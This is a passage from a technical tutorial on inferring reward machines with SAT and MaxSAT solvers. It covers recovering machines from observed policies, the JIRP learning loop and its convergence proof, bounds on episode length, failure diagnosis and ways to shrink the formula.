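For the button task with u_max = 3, the theorem requires sequences of nine events, although three events were enough. The number of sequences typically grows exponentially with depth, so a large bound can easily make the guarantee impractical.

#### Why an upper bound is needed at all

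The algorithm searches for the smallest n as before. When rewards are recorded, the search needs no upper bound on the size of the true machine, because the result is minimal for the given sample regardless. Here the result must match the agent's behaviour on all sequences, including those longer than any observed. Without an upper bound u_max on the size of the true machine, no finite depth of observation is enough, because the agent's behaviour could change after the last observed event. A larger u_max requires more data, but the guarantee no longer holds if u_max is smaller than the true machine.

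Much shallower data can be enough if all the remaining solutions are policy-equivalent, for example because they are renamed copies of one machine. To check this, the program should list the solutions with u_max states, not just those with the smallest satisfiable n. The true machine, with spare states added if necessary, is always among the solutions with u_max states, but it may be missing from the smallest ones if the data are too shallow to rule out machines with too few states.

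### Four small tasks with exact policies

Shehab and colleagues tested the method with the solver Z3 on two grid worlds and two block-stacking tasks. In the patrol task, an agent has to visit four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The hallway version has a smaller grid with a corridor between the rooms, so the shortest sequence that reaches the machine's last state grows from ABC to AHBHC. In the stacking task, a robot must arrange three blocks into three configurations in order. The table also shows the depth that the theorem requires if u_max is the true number of machine states:

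| Task | Environment states | Depth used | Depth in theorem | Negative examples | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, with non-stuttering | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol, without | 16 | 6 | 256 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stacking in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stacking, one configuration forbidden | 60 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

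The solver recovered the true transitions in the first three tasks. For patrol it found six solutions, one for each of the 3! ways to name the states other than the initial one, and for stacking in order it found two. Numbering the states breadth-first would have left one solution in each case.

Non-stuttering made solving the patrol formula almost nine times faster. Shehab and colleagues report that it saved far more time in passing the negative examples to the solver, a step the solving times above don't include. Anyone building such a system should therefore measure the time for both steps.

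#### When success and failure look the same

In the last task, the robot should build configuration a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 and then nothing. The true machine has a separate state for each of these outcomes. In both states, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random, and no negative example can separate the two.

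The solver found more than 1,000 four-state transition structures that fit the policy, but only one with three states, apart from renaming the states. The smaller machine explains the robot's behaviour because the rewards for entering a state can still make success more rewarding than failure. But someone reading it to learn the robot's objective would miss that one ending gives reward forever and the other gives none.

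### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

In practice, an observer must estimate the action probabilities from a finite number of demonstrations, which makes small differences hard to detect. In the button task, the probability of pressing a differs by 8 percentage points between v0 and v1. Detecting this difference at three standard errors takes about 700 observations after each of the two prefixes. Telling v0 from v2 takes about 3,400. An agent with a smaller λ acts more decisively, so fewer observations are enough.

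Shehab and colleagues use a confidence bound to decide whether two estimated distributions really differ. Some of the resulting negative examples will still be wrong, and they cause the same trouble for an exact solver as wrong event labels. Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to weighted MaxSAT and encode the negative examples as soft clauses.

They tested this on a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They trained the arm with an ordinary reward for approaching the current target and switched targets whenever it reached one. A million trajectories of 160 steps gave these results, where α is the threshold for the confidence bound:

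| α | Negative examples | Share that were wrong | MaxSAT solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 4 |

Even with the strictest threshold, about 12 examples were wrong, and the formula had no solution when all negative examples were hard constraints. MaxSAT found four solutions, which were two different machines with two numberings each. Shehab and colleagues got the same two machines when they used the true machine to remove the wrong examples. The remaining ambiguity therefore comes from what the demonstrations left out, so a better statistical test would not resolve it.

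They also applied the method to real mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. Using three event labels (water, home and everywhere else), they recovered a reward machine from the trajectories of only the mice whose access to water was restricted. The true machine is unknown, so this result is harder to judge than the simulated ones. The method also assumes that behaviour depends only on the current location and a fixed machine. If a mouse's behaviour changes because it is tired or still learning the maze, the recovered machine may wrongly represent that change as task memory.

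### When the event labels are unknown too

All the methods so far start with event labels that a designer has chosen. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) does not need these labels. Its input is a set of environment state sequences and the agent's action probabilities after each sequence. The solver has to find both the machine and the function that assigns an event label to each environment state.

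The formula keeps the edge variables and adds a variable label(k, ℓ) for each environment state k and event label ℓ, with exactly one label per state. If the environment enters state k while the machine is in p, the machine moves to q when k has some label ℓ that leads from p to q. With x variables, we can write this as

x(τ, p) ∧ label(k, ℓ) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → x(τk, q)

where τ is a sequence of environment states and τk is the same sequence followed by k. Negative examples work as before, except that they are now pairs of state sequences. The same depth, |S|·u_max², is sufficient, and the proof again cuts out repeated combinations.

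A designer could avoid the new variables by treating every environment state as its own event label. For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four machine states, that would leave 64 transitions to determine. Using four shared labels reduces this to 16 transitions, plus a label for each of the 16 cells. Cells with the same label must also have the same effect in any given machine state, so evidence about one cell helps determine the others.

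#### More ways to rename a solution

The names of the labels are arbitrary, like those of the machine's states. Shehab and colleagues fix the label of the first environment state, which still leaves 3! ways to name the other labels in the patrol task. The machine's states can also be named in 3! ways, so there are 36 copies of each solution.

Allowing more labels than the task needs can also keep a program from stopping. A limit equal to the number of environment states excludes no labelling, since none can use more, but it may be higher than the task needs. With five labels in a four-label task, for example, the solver could divide the cells of room A between two labels that have identical effects. The resulting solutions describe the same task but are not renamed copies of each other, so a program that stops only when all solutions are renamed copies would never stop.

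#### Choosing which trajectories to examine

Many sequences of cells pass through the same sequence of rooms, so the data are very repetitive. At depth 9, the patrol task has 382,000 state sequences and about 414 million negative examples, which take up almost 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random 5,000 for each final cell, at most 80,000 in total. These were enough to recover the true machine and the correct grouping of cells, up to the 36 renamings. The method also succeeded when they changed the shapes of the rooms.

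Their active algorithm avoids collecting all these examples:

1. It solves the formula with all sequences up to a small depth and takes a sample of the solutions.
2. It searches for pairs of sequences, one step longer than before, that end in the same environment state and that at least one sampled solution puts in the same machine state.
3. It ranks the pairs by how evenly the sampled solutions disagree about them. The best pair is one where half the solutions put both sequences in the same machine state and half do not.
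4. It looks up the agent's behaviour for the highest-ranked pairs, adds those that turn out to be negative examples, and solves again.
5. It repeats this with longer sequences until all solutions are renamed copies of one another.

An evenly split pair eliminates about half the solutions if the agent's behaviour differs after the two sequences. If the behaviour is the same, the pair eliminates nothing, because the machine could still be in different states. The search is therefore slower than one that halves the solutions at every step.

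In the patrol task, the algorithm started at depth 6 with 1,152 solutions, or 32 different ones if each has 36 copies. It examined up to 250 pairs at each further depth. When it compared pairs using 200 sampled solutions, 96.6% of the 30 trials reached the correct set of 36 by depth 13, compared with 83.3% when it used 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average. Breadth-first numbering might also help here, since a sample of 100 solutions currently contains many copies of the same few machines.

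The costs of the two approaches were:

| | All sequences, depth 9 | Active choice, depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| State sequences | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solving time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active method saves far more memory than time. It spent 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds of solving time on the initial formula at depth 6, so its solving time depends largely on the starting depth.

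In another task, a robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The search started at a shallower depth of 3, where there were more than 150,000 solutions, of which the program kept 10,000. With 100 sampled solutions, all 15 trials still reached the correct machine and labelling by depth 12. With 50, the trials needed up to depth 18, and random choice made no real progress even at depth 20. Using every sequence was impractical beyond depth 10.

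These environments have 16 cells, and the algorithm has access to the agent's exact action probabilities after any history it chooses. A simulated expert can provide these probabilities, but recordings of an animal can't, and estimating them would again produce wrong negative examples like those seen with the robot arm. Shehab and colleagues suggest handling such errors with the statistical methods from their earlier paper. They also propose stopping as soon as all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, which would end the search sooner when several machines explain the agent's behaviour equally well.

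## Running the solver inside a reinforcement learning loop

An agent that observes its own rewards can collect traces while it learns. But it needs a reward machine to learn well, and inferring one requires traces from exploration. In JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), by Xu and colleagues, the agent treats its current hypothesis as the true reward machine, and the algorithm infers a new one only when an episode's rewards contradict the current one.

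1. Start with any hypothesis, an empty sample X and one value function for each state of the hypothesis.
2. Run an episode with a fixed number of steps. Record the event labels and rewards, and update the value functions along the way.
3. Run the hypothesis on the recorded event labels. If it outputs the rewards that the agent received, keep the hypothesis and the value functions and return to step 2.
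4. Otherwise, the trace is a counterexample. Add it to X, infer a minimal machine consistent with X, reset the value functions and return to step 2.

### Learning for every machine state at once

In step 2 the agent uses QRM, the q-learning algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues published together with reward machines. For each machine state v, QRM keeps a function q_v(s, x), which estimates the discounted future reward for taking action x in environment state s while the machine is in v. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes takes a random one. After a step from s to s′ with event label ℓ, the program makes this update:

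q_v(s, x) ← (1 − α) q_v(s, x) + α [r + γ max q_v′(s′, x′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, v′ = δ(v, ℓ) is the next machine state, and the maximum is over all actions x′. After each step, QRM makes the update for every machine state. For states that the machine is not in, the reward function σ gives the reward that the step would have earned there.

In the button task, with the true machine, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at 0, suppose the agent presses b and then a. It earns nothing. But the machine outputs 1 for b in v1, so the first press already raises the value of b in v1 to 0.5. The second press leads from v0 to v1, whose best action is now worth 0.5, so a in v0 gets the value 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The same calculation applies to a in v1, which stays in v1:

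| Machine state | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| v1 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| v2 | 0 | 0 |

These values favour a in v0 and b in v1, which is the optimal policy, although the agent has yet to receive a reward.

JIRP doesn't have access to the true reward machine, so it updates the value function for the hypothesis's current state with the reward the agent received, and those for all other states with the rewards the hypothesis predicts. Errors in the hypothesis therefore spread to the value functions as quickly as correct predictions do, which is one reason to reset the value functions after each inference.

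### The loop on the button task

We start with a one-state hypothesis that always outputs 0. JIRP stores the whole trace of an episode, but here we keep each counterexample only up to its first wrong reward:

| Counterexample | Rewards received | Rewards predicted | States in the next hypothesis | What the next hypothesis rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | every b |
| b | 0 | 1 | 2 | every b after the first a |
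| abb | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | the first b after each new a |
| abab | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | depends on the free transitions |

The first two counterexamples don't depend on any free transition. The starting hypothesis predicts 0 everywhere. The next machine has only one state, so every transition leads back to it, and the trace ab fixes both of its rewards.

After ab and b, the solver needs two states, with a leading from v0 to v1, but the sample doesn't determine where b leads from v1. The third counterexample depends on this choice. The table assumes that b stays in v1, so the machine predicts 1 for the second b of abb. (The table also assumes self-loops for b in v0 and for a in v1, the latter with reward 0.) If b instead leads from v1 back to v0, the machine predicts abb correctly, and abab becomes the third counterexample. A two-state machine can still explain ab, b and abab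 if b stays in v1 and a leads from v1 to v0. That machine fails on abb, and the next one has three states. The sizes are 1, 2, 2 and 3 in both cases.

The fourth trace, abab, is a counterexample however the solver sets the free transitions. Once the sample contains abb, b must lead from v1 to v0, and the two-state machine then gives the wrong last reward on abab before it takes any free transition.

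The final sample has the same prefix tree as the button sample, so the same 108 three-state machines fit it. With self-loops and zero rewards as defaults, only one wrong machine remains, and abaab refutes it.

#### Which mistakes the agent finds quickly

After the first reward, the agent tends to find counterexamples by pursuing the rewards the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis rewards every b, the best policy presses b at once and earns 0. If it rewards every b after the first a, the best policy is a followed by repeated b, which produces abb. If it rewards the first b after each new a, the best sequence is abab. Even the last wrong machine has a best policy that begins with abaab.

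The opposite mistake is harder to find. A hypothesis that predicts 0 where the true reward is 1 gives the agent no reason to try that transition, so only random exploration can reveal the error. The starting hypothesis makes this mistake on every transition whose true reward is 1. One could set unseen rewards to the highest recorded value instead of 0, to draw the agent towards untested transitions, but each overestimate the agent discovers would trigger another inference.

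### Why the hypothesis stops changing

Xu and colleagues prove that, with long enough episodes, JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The core of the proof is that the hypothesis can change only finitely many times:

- No hypothesis comes back. Each one is inconsistent with the counterexample that ended it, while all later ones are consistent with that trace.
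- The number of states never falls. The new machine also fits the old, smaller sample, so if it had fewer states than its predecessor, the predecessor would not have been minimal.
- No hypothesis has more states than the true machine, because the true machine is consistent with every sample the agent can collect.

There are only finitely many machines up to that size, so the changes must end. This argument needs a finite set of possible rewards, since a machine with real-valued outputs could keep changing forever. The SAT encoding meets this requirement because it uses only rewards from the sample, and the true machine has finitely many rewards.

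The last hypothesis must be correct on all attainable event-label sequences. If it were wrong on one, it would also be wrong on one that fits into an episode. Because the agent acts randomly, each such sequence has a positive probability in every episode, so the agent would almost surely produce it eventually and the hypothesis would change again. Once the agent has this last hypothesis, it faces an ordinary Markovian problem whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state, and the usual convergence theorem for q-learning applies.

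The proof gives no useful bound on the time. There are 46,916 machines with two event labels, two rewards and up to three states, but the button run needed four or five inferences.

### Starting each search at the last n

Since the minimum never falls, the program can start each search at the size of the current hypothesis. It then refutes each size only once in the whole run. In the button run, this takes two refutations, compared with four when every search starts from n = 1. The savings grow when the hypothesis stays the same size for longer. If it has five states for ten inferences in a row, starting from n = 1 each time means repeating the slowest proof, that four states are too few, nine extra times.

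The shortcut is valid only while constraints accumulate, so it fails if the program discards advice or removes a trace. It also requires exact minimality, so if the program ever treats a timeout as a refutation, the error persists for the rest of the run.

#### What the solver can keep between calls

A new trace adds edges to the prefix tree and changes none of the old ones. At the same n, the solver can therefore keep most of the formula, along with the clauses it has learned from conflicts:

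| Part of the formula | When a new trace arrives |
|---|---|
| Initial state, exactly one target, at most one reward | keep |
| Run propagation and reward agreement | keep, and add clauses for the new edges |
| Different states for conflicting prefixes | keep, and add the new conflicts |
| Breadth-first numbering | keep, unless the trace contains a new event label |
| At least one reward | replace if the trace contains a new reward value |
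| Self-loop rule for unused transitions | replace, because the trace may use them |

When the trace abab arrives in the button run, the formula for n = 2 has 42 clauses. The program keeps all of them and adds 12 more for the two new edges. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the program adds a third state as described earlier.

The agent often discovers new reward values as it explores. The simplest solution is to leave out the "at least one reward" clauses and use default rewards for free transitions. A new event label affects some of the numbering clauses, because the definition of "some event leads from vi to vj" lists all the labels. The program can either declare all possible labels at the start or put the affected clauses under an activation literal. If the program fixes the states of a clique instead of using numbering clauses, it can extend the clique as new conflicts appear, but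 it must retract the old assignments to switch to a different clique.

Xu and colleagues list incremental inference as future work, so they did not measure how much time it saves. The savings may be modest, since Zakirzyanov's gradual method for DFAs helped only on large samples. Starting each search at the previous machine's number of states is easier to implement and avoids proving again that smaller machines cannot fit the traces, so it should come first.

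### How long the episodes must be

The theorem requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1)(|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the true machine. For the button task, the minimum is 15 steps. For an office grid with 108 cells and a four-state machine, the minimum is about 3.2 × 10^33 steps, while Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiment.

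The number is huge because the proof describes attainable sequences by turning the environment into a DFA that reads event labels and tracks the set of states the agent could be in. With 108 cells, there are 2^108 possible sets. The proof combines this DFA with a DFA for each of the two machines, then uses the fact that two DFAs accepting different languages must differ on some string shorter than the sum of their sizes.

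A much smaller number is enough. A shortest trajectory that exposes an error never repeats a combination of environment state, true machine state and hypothesis state, because cutting out the steps between the repeats would give a shorter one, as in the proof for observed policies. The hypothesis has no more states than the true machine, so the trajectory has at most |M|·|A|² steps, which is 9 for the button task and 1,728 for the office.

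Neider and colleagues give a related bound for the version with advice. It is the larger of two terms: 2^|M|·(|A|+1) times the size of the largest advice DFA, and |M|(|A|+1)². The second term has no exponential factor and comes to 2,700 steps for the same office. The first appears to be needed for refuting wrong advice, which a run without advice doesn't have to do.

The experiment's 1,000 steps are therefore below every proven bound here, though the smallest bound is only 1.7 times as large. In practice an error usually shows much sooner, since these bounds allow for the worst possible map and hypothesis.

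#### What the guarantee is worth

Even with long enough episodes, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually find the correct machine, with no bound on how long this takes. Suppose the agent has four actions and acts randomly 10% of the time. Each action that it doesn't currently prefer has a probability of 2.5%, so a particular detour of 20 such actions will eventually occur, but its probability is only about 10^−32 per episode.

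The guarantee is still useful for judging a design. If exploration never stops, the loop cannot settle permanently on a machine that makes wrong predictions. The proof no longer applies as it stands if, for example, the program gradually reduces the share of random actions to zero or ends episodes at the first reward.

The final machine also only has to be correct on attainable sequences. In their vehicle experiment, Xu and colleagues inferred a machine that differed from the true one but agreed with it on every sequence the car could produce. Such a machine can be smaller than the true one. If button a jammed after its first press, abab would be unattainable, and the two-state machine that rewards the first b after each new a would never make a mistake. After someone repaired the button, the same machine would wrongly predict a second reward on abab. A learned reward machine should therefore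 be tested again whenever the environment changes, even if the task stays the same.

### Collecting counterexamples in batches

Inferring a new machine after every counterexample can take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues store counterexamples in a separate set and check it after every N episodes. If it isn't empty, they add all its traces to X and infer one new machine. This keeps the convergence guarantee, because the added traces still rule out the previous machine.

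A larger N reduces how often the solver runs but can waste experience, because the agent may spend many episodes following a hypothesis that earlier traces have already contradicted. In the office experiment, N was 30 and episodes had 1,000 steps, so up to 30,000 steps could pass between two inferences, and up to 30 traces of 1,000 steps could enter the sample at once. These traces often expose the same mistake, so they enlarge the formula without adding much new information.

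A program can reduce this in two ways. It can cut each trace after the first reward that the hypothesis predicts incorrectly, as in the button run. The shortened trace still refutes the hypothesis, but the program loses whatever the rest of the episode would have revealed. It can also add one counterexample, infer a machine, and add another stored trace only if the new machine fails on it.

The traces that the hypothesis predicted correctly are also worth keeping. Suppose the agent in the button task records b, abb and abab before the first inference. The starting hypothesis correctly predicts 0 for b, so JIRP stores only the other two. A two-state machine in which b earns 1 in the initial state is consistent with both, and the agent must press b again to find out that this machine is wrong. A program that logged all traces could test the new machine on them, find the error before the next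 episode, and move directly to searching for a three-state machine.

### Transferring value functions

Resetting the value functions discards everything the agent has learned about moving around. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues copy a value function from an old machine state to a new one if the two states are equivalent. Two states are equivalent if their machines, started in those states, output the same rewards on every event-label sequence.

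The proof that equivalent states have the same optimal values is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, both states offer the same rewards. With more steps, the first reward is the same, and the event leads to two states that are again equivalent. The values therefore agree for every number of steps, and so do their limits.

To test whether a state in one machine is equivalent to a state in another, a program starts each machine in its state and follows every event label from each pair of states it reaches. If any pair gives different rewards for the same label, the starting states are not equivalent. Two five-state machines have only 25 pairs of states, so the test takes almost no time compared with the inference.

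Whether two states are equivalent depends only on what can happen after them, so a correction late in a task affects all the states before it. If the correction concerns what follows the third of four places, none of the states leading there keep their values. A correction near the beginning does not affect later states. In the button run, only one of the four inferences allows a transfer. In that inference, state v1 of the machine that rewards every b after the first a is equivalent to the only state of its predecessor, which rewarded every b.

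Free transitions can also prevent a transfer unnecessarily. If the solver picks a different target for an event that has never occurred, two states that have behaved identically so far are no longer equivalent. Using the same defaults for free transitions after every inference avoids many of these cases. Alternatively, the program can compare the states only on event labels it has seen. The theorem about equal values then no longer applies, but tabular Q-learning converges from any starting values, so a poor transfer only delays convergence.

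### The original case studies

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP with batching and transfer in three settings: the car that must stop correctly at intersections, a 9 × 12 office and a 21 × 21 Minecraft-like grid. The last two had four tasks each, such as visiting the office, fetching coffee, returning to the office and then collecting the mail. In both grids, the agent sometimes slipped into an adjacent cell. The figures come from ten runs, averaged over the tasks:

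| Setting | Steps per episode | N | JIRP optimal within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero after up to 2 million |
| Office | 1,000 | 30 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 |
| Minecraft | 400 | 30 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 |

Batching kept the number of inferences small. If all episodes ran to their full length, at most 10 inferences could take place before convergence in the vehicle task, 5 in the office task and 33 in Minecraft.

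All of these runs used a polynomial-time heuristic instead of a SAT solver to infer the machines, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them. The heuristic was RPNI, mentioned in the first section, as implemented in the automata library libalf. The runs show that alternating between learning a machine and learning a policy can work well, but they provide no evidence about how fast exact inference is or whether it helps.

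The baselines were also at a disadvantage. One was Q-learning with an extra bit for each event, which recorded whether the event had occurred but not its order or repetition. In the button task, the bits are the same after ab, when the agent has received the reward, and after ba, when it hasn't. In the office task above, they can't distinguish the first visit to the coffee machine from the return to the office. The other baseline was a hierarchical learner in which a high-level controller chose which event to pursue next and neural networks chose the actions. Neider and colleagues note that such a learner may miss the optimal policy even when given the true reward machine.

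On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues list three baselines instead of two and claim that sampling efficiency can improve by "at least 20 times". That factor matches the result on the vehicle task, where the baselines still earned almost no reward after 20 times as many steps.

### Running the loop with a SAT solver

The clearest measurements of the exact version come from running AdvisoRL without advice, which makes it JIRP with SAT inference, or what Neider and colleagues call JIRP-SAT. Exact inference took a median total of 149 seconds per run, which was practical for a single office task despite the earlier judgement that SAT doesn't scale to large problems. It was still a noticeable part of the running time, and Neider and colleagues describe inference time as negligible compared with the simulation only for the runs with more detailed advice.

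They also compared JIRP with a hierarchical learner and a deep Q-learning agent that could see the last 200 event labels. The second is a stronger baseline than Q-learning with one bit per event, because the 200 labels preserve the order and repetition of events. In a 2023 talk, Neider reports that, of the three methods, only JIRP converged to an optimal policy in the office world.

No experiment here runs RPNI and SAT in the same loop on the same task, so it is unclear whether minimal hypotheses reduce the number of episodes, and whether any reduction would make up for the extra solving time.

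Corazza et al. and Alsadat et al. keep the loop but change the inference step. Existing code can be used to try the loop. The repository *stochastic reward machines* includes JIRP as an option alongside the version for noisy rewards, and *JIRP LRM*, by Xu, Wu et al., includes both JIRP and a later algorithm for active inference, AFRAI-RL.

### How failure shows

The convergence proof implies that, in an exact run that only adds constraints, n can't fall and a trace already in the sample can't be a counterexample to a later hypothesis. If either happens, the program has a bug or has treated a timeout as a refutation. It helps to log n, the solving time and the position of the first wrong reward at every inference.

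#### The number of states keeps rising

If n grows past any size the designer considers plausible, one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The hypothesis can't have more states than the true machine, so steady growth means the true machine is very large or doesn't exist. Noisy rewards are a common cause, as are wrong event labels like those Verginis and colleagues studied.

Some rules also need unlimited memory. For example, if the agent earns 1 whenever it has pressed a and b equally often, the machine needs a different state for every difference between the two counts, so longer episodes lead to larger machines. The first wrong reward in each counterexample often shows why a machine keeps growing. Small differences between rewards suggest noise, and errors that appear only after long repetitions suggest a rule that requires counting.

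If the program limits n and falls back on the last hypothesis, it should report that this hypothesis contradicts the sample.

#### The program keeps inferring machines of the same size

If n stays constant but counterexamples keep arriving, the agent is probably determining free transitions one at a time. Each counterexample rules out the current machine but may rule out few others. The 108 machines for the button sample could require up to 107 further inferences, although four well-chosen traces were enough to identify the true one.

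The solver calls are often fast in this situation because they don't need a new refutation. Repeated restarts are a bigger problem because they erase what the value functions have learned. Larger batches, fixed defaults and a log of old traces reduce the number of restarts.

#### The agent never finds the reward

The least visible failure occurs when the agent never finds a counterexample. If the agent never earns a reward, every trace fits an initial hypothesis that all rewards are 0, so the program never calls the solver and the log contains no errors. JIRP doesn't help with exploration at this stage, because a one-state machine with zero rewards gives the agent nothing to aim for.

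All actions have the same value here, so the way the program breaks ties matters. If it always takes the first action on the list, an agent with four actions that explores 10% of the time will take that action on 92.5% of its steps. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

The same problem can occur after the first reward. If a task gives a reward of 1 for coffee and 10 for a longer errand, the agent may learn to fetch the coffee reliably and never complete the errand. Its hypothesis remains stable and predicts every reward the agent receives. Counting how often the agent has used each transition helps identify untested parts of the task, but these counts can't reveal a reward that depends on a distinction the machine doesn't yet make.

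A hypothesis can be stable and correct but still not help the agent, as Neider and colleagues saw in the taxi task. If the hypothesis has stopped changing but the policy isn't improving, more traces of the same kind won't help, and the designer should check whether the agent needs to remember something that the rewards don't depend on.

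## Scaling limits and the alternatives to exact solving

An exact solver can fail because the formula grows too large for the computer's memory, or because the search takes days even when the formula fits easily. Shorter traces help reduce the formula's size but may do little to speed up the search.

### What drives the cost

Suppose an agent records 50 episodes of 1,000 steps with little overlap. The prefix tree then has up to 50,000 edges, and each edge needs n² run propagation clauses. That gives 800,000 clauses for n = 4 and 5 million for n = 10. If the traces contain 16 event labels and two reward values, the whole formula for n = 4 has about a million clauses. Doubling one quantity at a time has very different effects:

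| Change | Clauses in the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,580 |
| 100,000 edges instead of 50,000 | 2,000,580 |
| 8 states instead of 4 | 3,603,976 |
| 32 event labels instead of 16 | 1,001,156 |
| 4 reward values instead of 2 | 1,000,900 |

Extra event labels barely affect the size of the formula, but they enlarge the search space. With four states, each extra label adds four transitions with four possible targets each, so there are 256 times as many transition functions. Rare labels also leave more transitions unconstrained by the traces, which leads to more counterexamples later. Extra reward values can make the search easier because they reveal more pairs of prefixes that can't share a state. Extra traces can help in the same way, even though they enlarge the formula.

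The last unsatisfiable call usually takes most of the total time, and clause counts are a poor guide to its difficulty. In the DFA benchmark of Dell'Erba and colleagues, the 100 ten-state problems had prefix trees of 1,322 to 1,378 nodes, so their formulas were nearly the same size. DFA-Inductor took 4 seconds on the easiest and 199 on the hardest. Going from 10 to 13 states should slightly more than double the number of propagation clauses, but the mean time grew at least sixteenfold.

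A program that spends most of its time writing and loading the formula needs less data, while one that spends most of its time on a single refutation needs better symmetry breaking or a smaller target.

### Measured limits for reward machines

Verginis and colleagues report that, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, inferring machines with more than seven states led to "unreasonably high computation times". They argue that seven states are enough for quite complicated tasks, such as those in Minecraft or Atari games, and suggest polynomial-time heuristics for larger machines.

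They don't report how long they waited or how many traces those failed attempts contained. If their formula fixes only the initial state, as the formula of Neider and colleagues does, an eight-state machine can be numbered in 5,040 ways. Adding constraints that force a breadth-first numbering might therefore raise the limit. DFA-Inductor, which has such constraints, solved all the ten-state problems above, though those had only two input symbols.

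Other experiments give only isolated data points, such as JIRP-SAT's median of 149 seconds per run on a task with four visits. The amount of data can be a misleading guide to solving time. On the four-state patrol task, with known event labels and no non-stuttering constraint, the solver took 7 seconds for 168,341 negative examples. When Shehab and colleagues gave it less than half as many with unknown labels, it took about two hours, though the sequences were also longer.

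Unlike the DFA experiments, none of these experiments varies the number of states while keeping the traces per state, event labels and time limit fixed, so their results don't form a benchmark. To estimate the limit for a particular task, one can generate random reward machines of increasing size, produce traces from them with the task's labels and episode lengths, and time the solver.

### Making the formula smaller

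The easiest reduction is to encode only the event labels that appear in the sample. This is safe as long as no advice refers to a label that doesn't appear. The other reductions need more care.

#### Deleting empty steps

In a grid world, most steps may have no event and no reward. Deleting these steps amounts to assuming that, in every state, the empty label leaves the machine in that state and gives a reward of 0. If 95% of the steps are empty, deleting them reduces the 50,000 edges to 2,500 and the 5 million propagation clauses for n = 10 to 250,000.

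The assumption fails when the reward depends on waiting. Suppose b earns 1 only if the agent waits for a step after pressing a. After the deletion, the sequence ab has rewards 0, 0 in one trace and 0, 1 in another, so the tree builder reports a contradiction.

A less obvious error can occur if empty steps sometimes earn a reward. For example, an agent might lose 1 on every empty step in a dangerous area and nothing elsewhere. If the program deletes only the unrewarded empty steps, the empty label appears in the solver's input only with a reward of −1, and the resulting machine may predict that reward in safe areas too. The program should keep all the empty steps if any of them earns a reward. Replaying the original traces on the finished machine catches the mistake.

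#### Shortening runs of the same event

Shehab and colleagues shorten runs of identical labels when they know the machine is non-stuttering. If the traces also record rewards, deleting the repeats loses information. In abb, the first b earns 1 and the second earns 0, so deleting the second b would lose the 0 reward.

The program can drop the node for abb and still encode the reward. Because a non-stuttering machine is in the same state after ab and abb, the clauses x(ab, p) → o(p, b, 0) cover the second b and every b that follows it in the run. A run of 100 b's then needs one edge and one extra set of reward clauses. The formula must also include the non-stuttering constraint. If two b's after the first earned different rewards, no non-stuttering machine fits the trace.

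#### Adding only the traces that fail

For long reward traces, the program can combine Zakirzyanov's gradual method with cutting each failed trace after its first wrong reward. If it needs 40 of these prefixes, averaging 60 steps each, the formula encodes at most 2,400 edges instead of 50,000. The final check still replays all 50,000 steps.

This approach assumes nothing about the task, but it needs more solver calls. It also saves little if the errors appear only near the ends of the traces.

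#### Cutting traces into segments

A program can also cut long traces into short segments and let the solver choose a starting state for each. Identical segments then need to appear only once, so a repetitive trace becomes much shorter. But the formula no longer requires one segment to start where the previous one ended.

In the button sample, a two-state machine fits the two-step segments if *a* switches between the states and *b* earns 1 in only one of them. Fitting the whole traces takes three states. A machine that fits the segments may therefore fail on the whole traces, but if no machine of a given size fits the segments, that size is too small.

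#### Merging equal endings

DFAMiner, by Dell'Erba and colleagues, replaces the prefix tree with the smallest automaton that stores exactly the same sample. Working backwards from the ends of the strings, it merges two nodes if they have the same accept/reject mark, or both have none, and their outgoing edges carry the same symbols to the same nodes. If the strings arrive in alphabetical order, it can merge finished branches as it goes, without holding the full tree in memory.

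For reward traces, the rewards on the outgoing edges must also match. For example, the tree for the traces abb, with rewards 0, 1, 0, and aabb, with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, has seven nodes. The nodes reached by ab and aab merge because the only recorded continuation from each is a b that earns 0. The ends of the two traces also merge, which leaves five nodes.

A merged node represents several histories, so the machine may reach it in different states, and the formula must allow this. In the button sample, the nodes b, abb and abab have no continuations and merge into one. An "at most one state" clause for that node would force b to lead to the same state from v0 and v2, which would exclude the true button machine. Neither the encoding of Dell'Erba and colleagues nor the basic reward machine formula has such a clause. The self-loop rule for unused transitions needs one, so that rule doesn't work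 with merged nodes.

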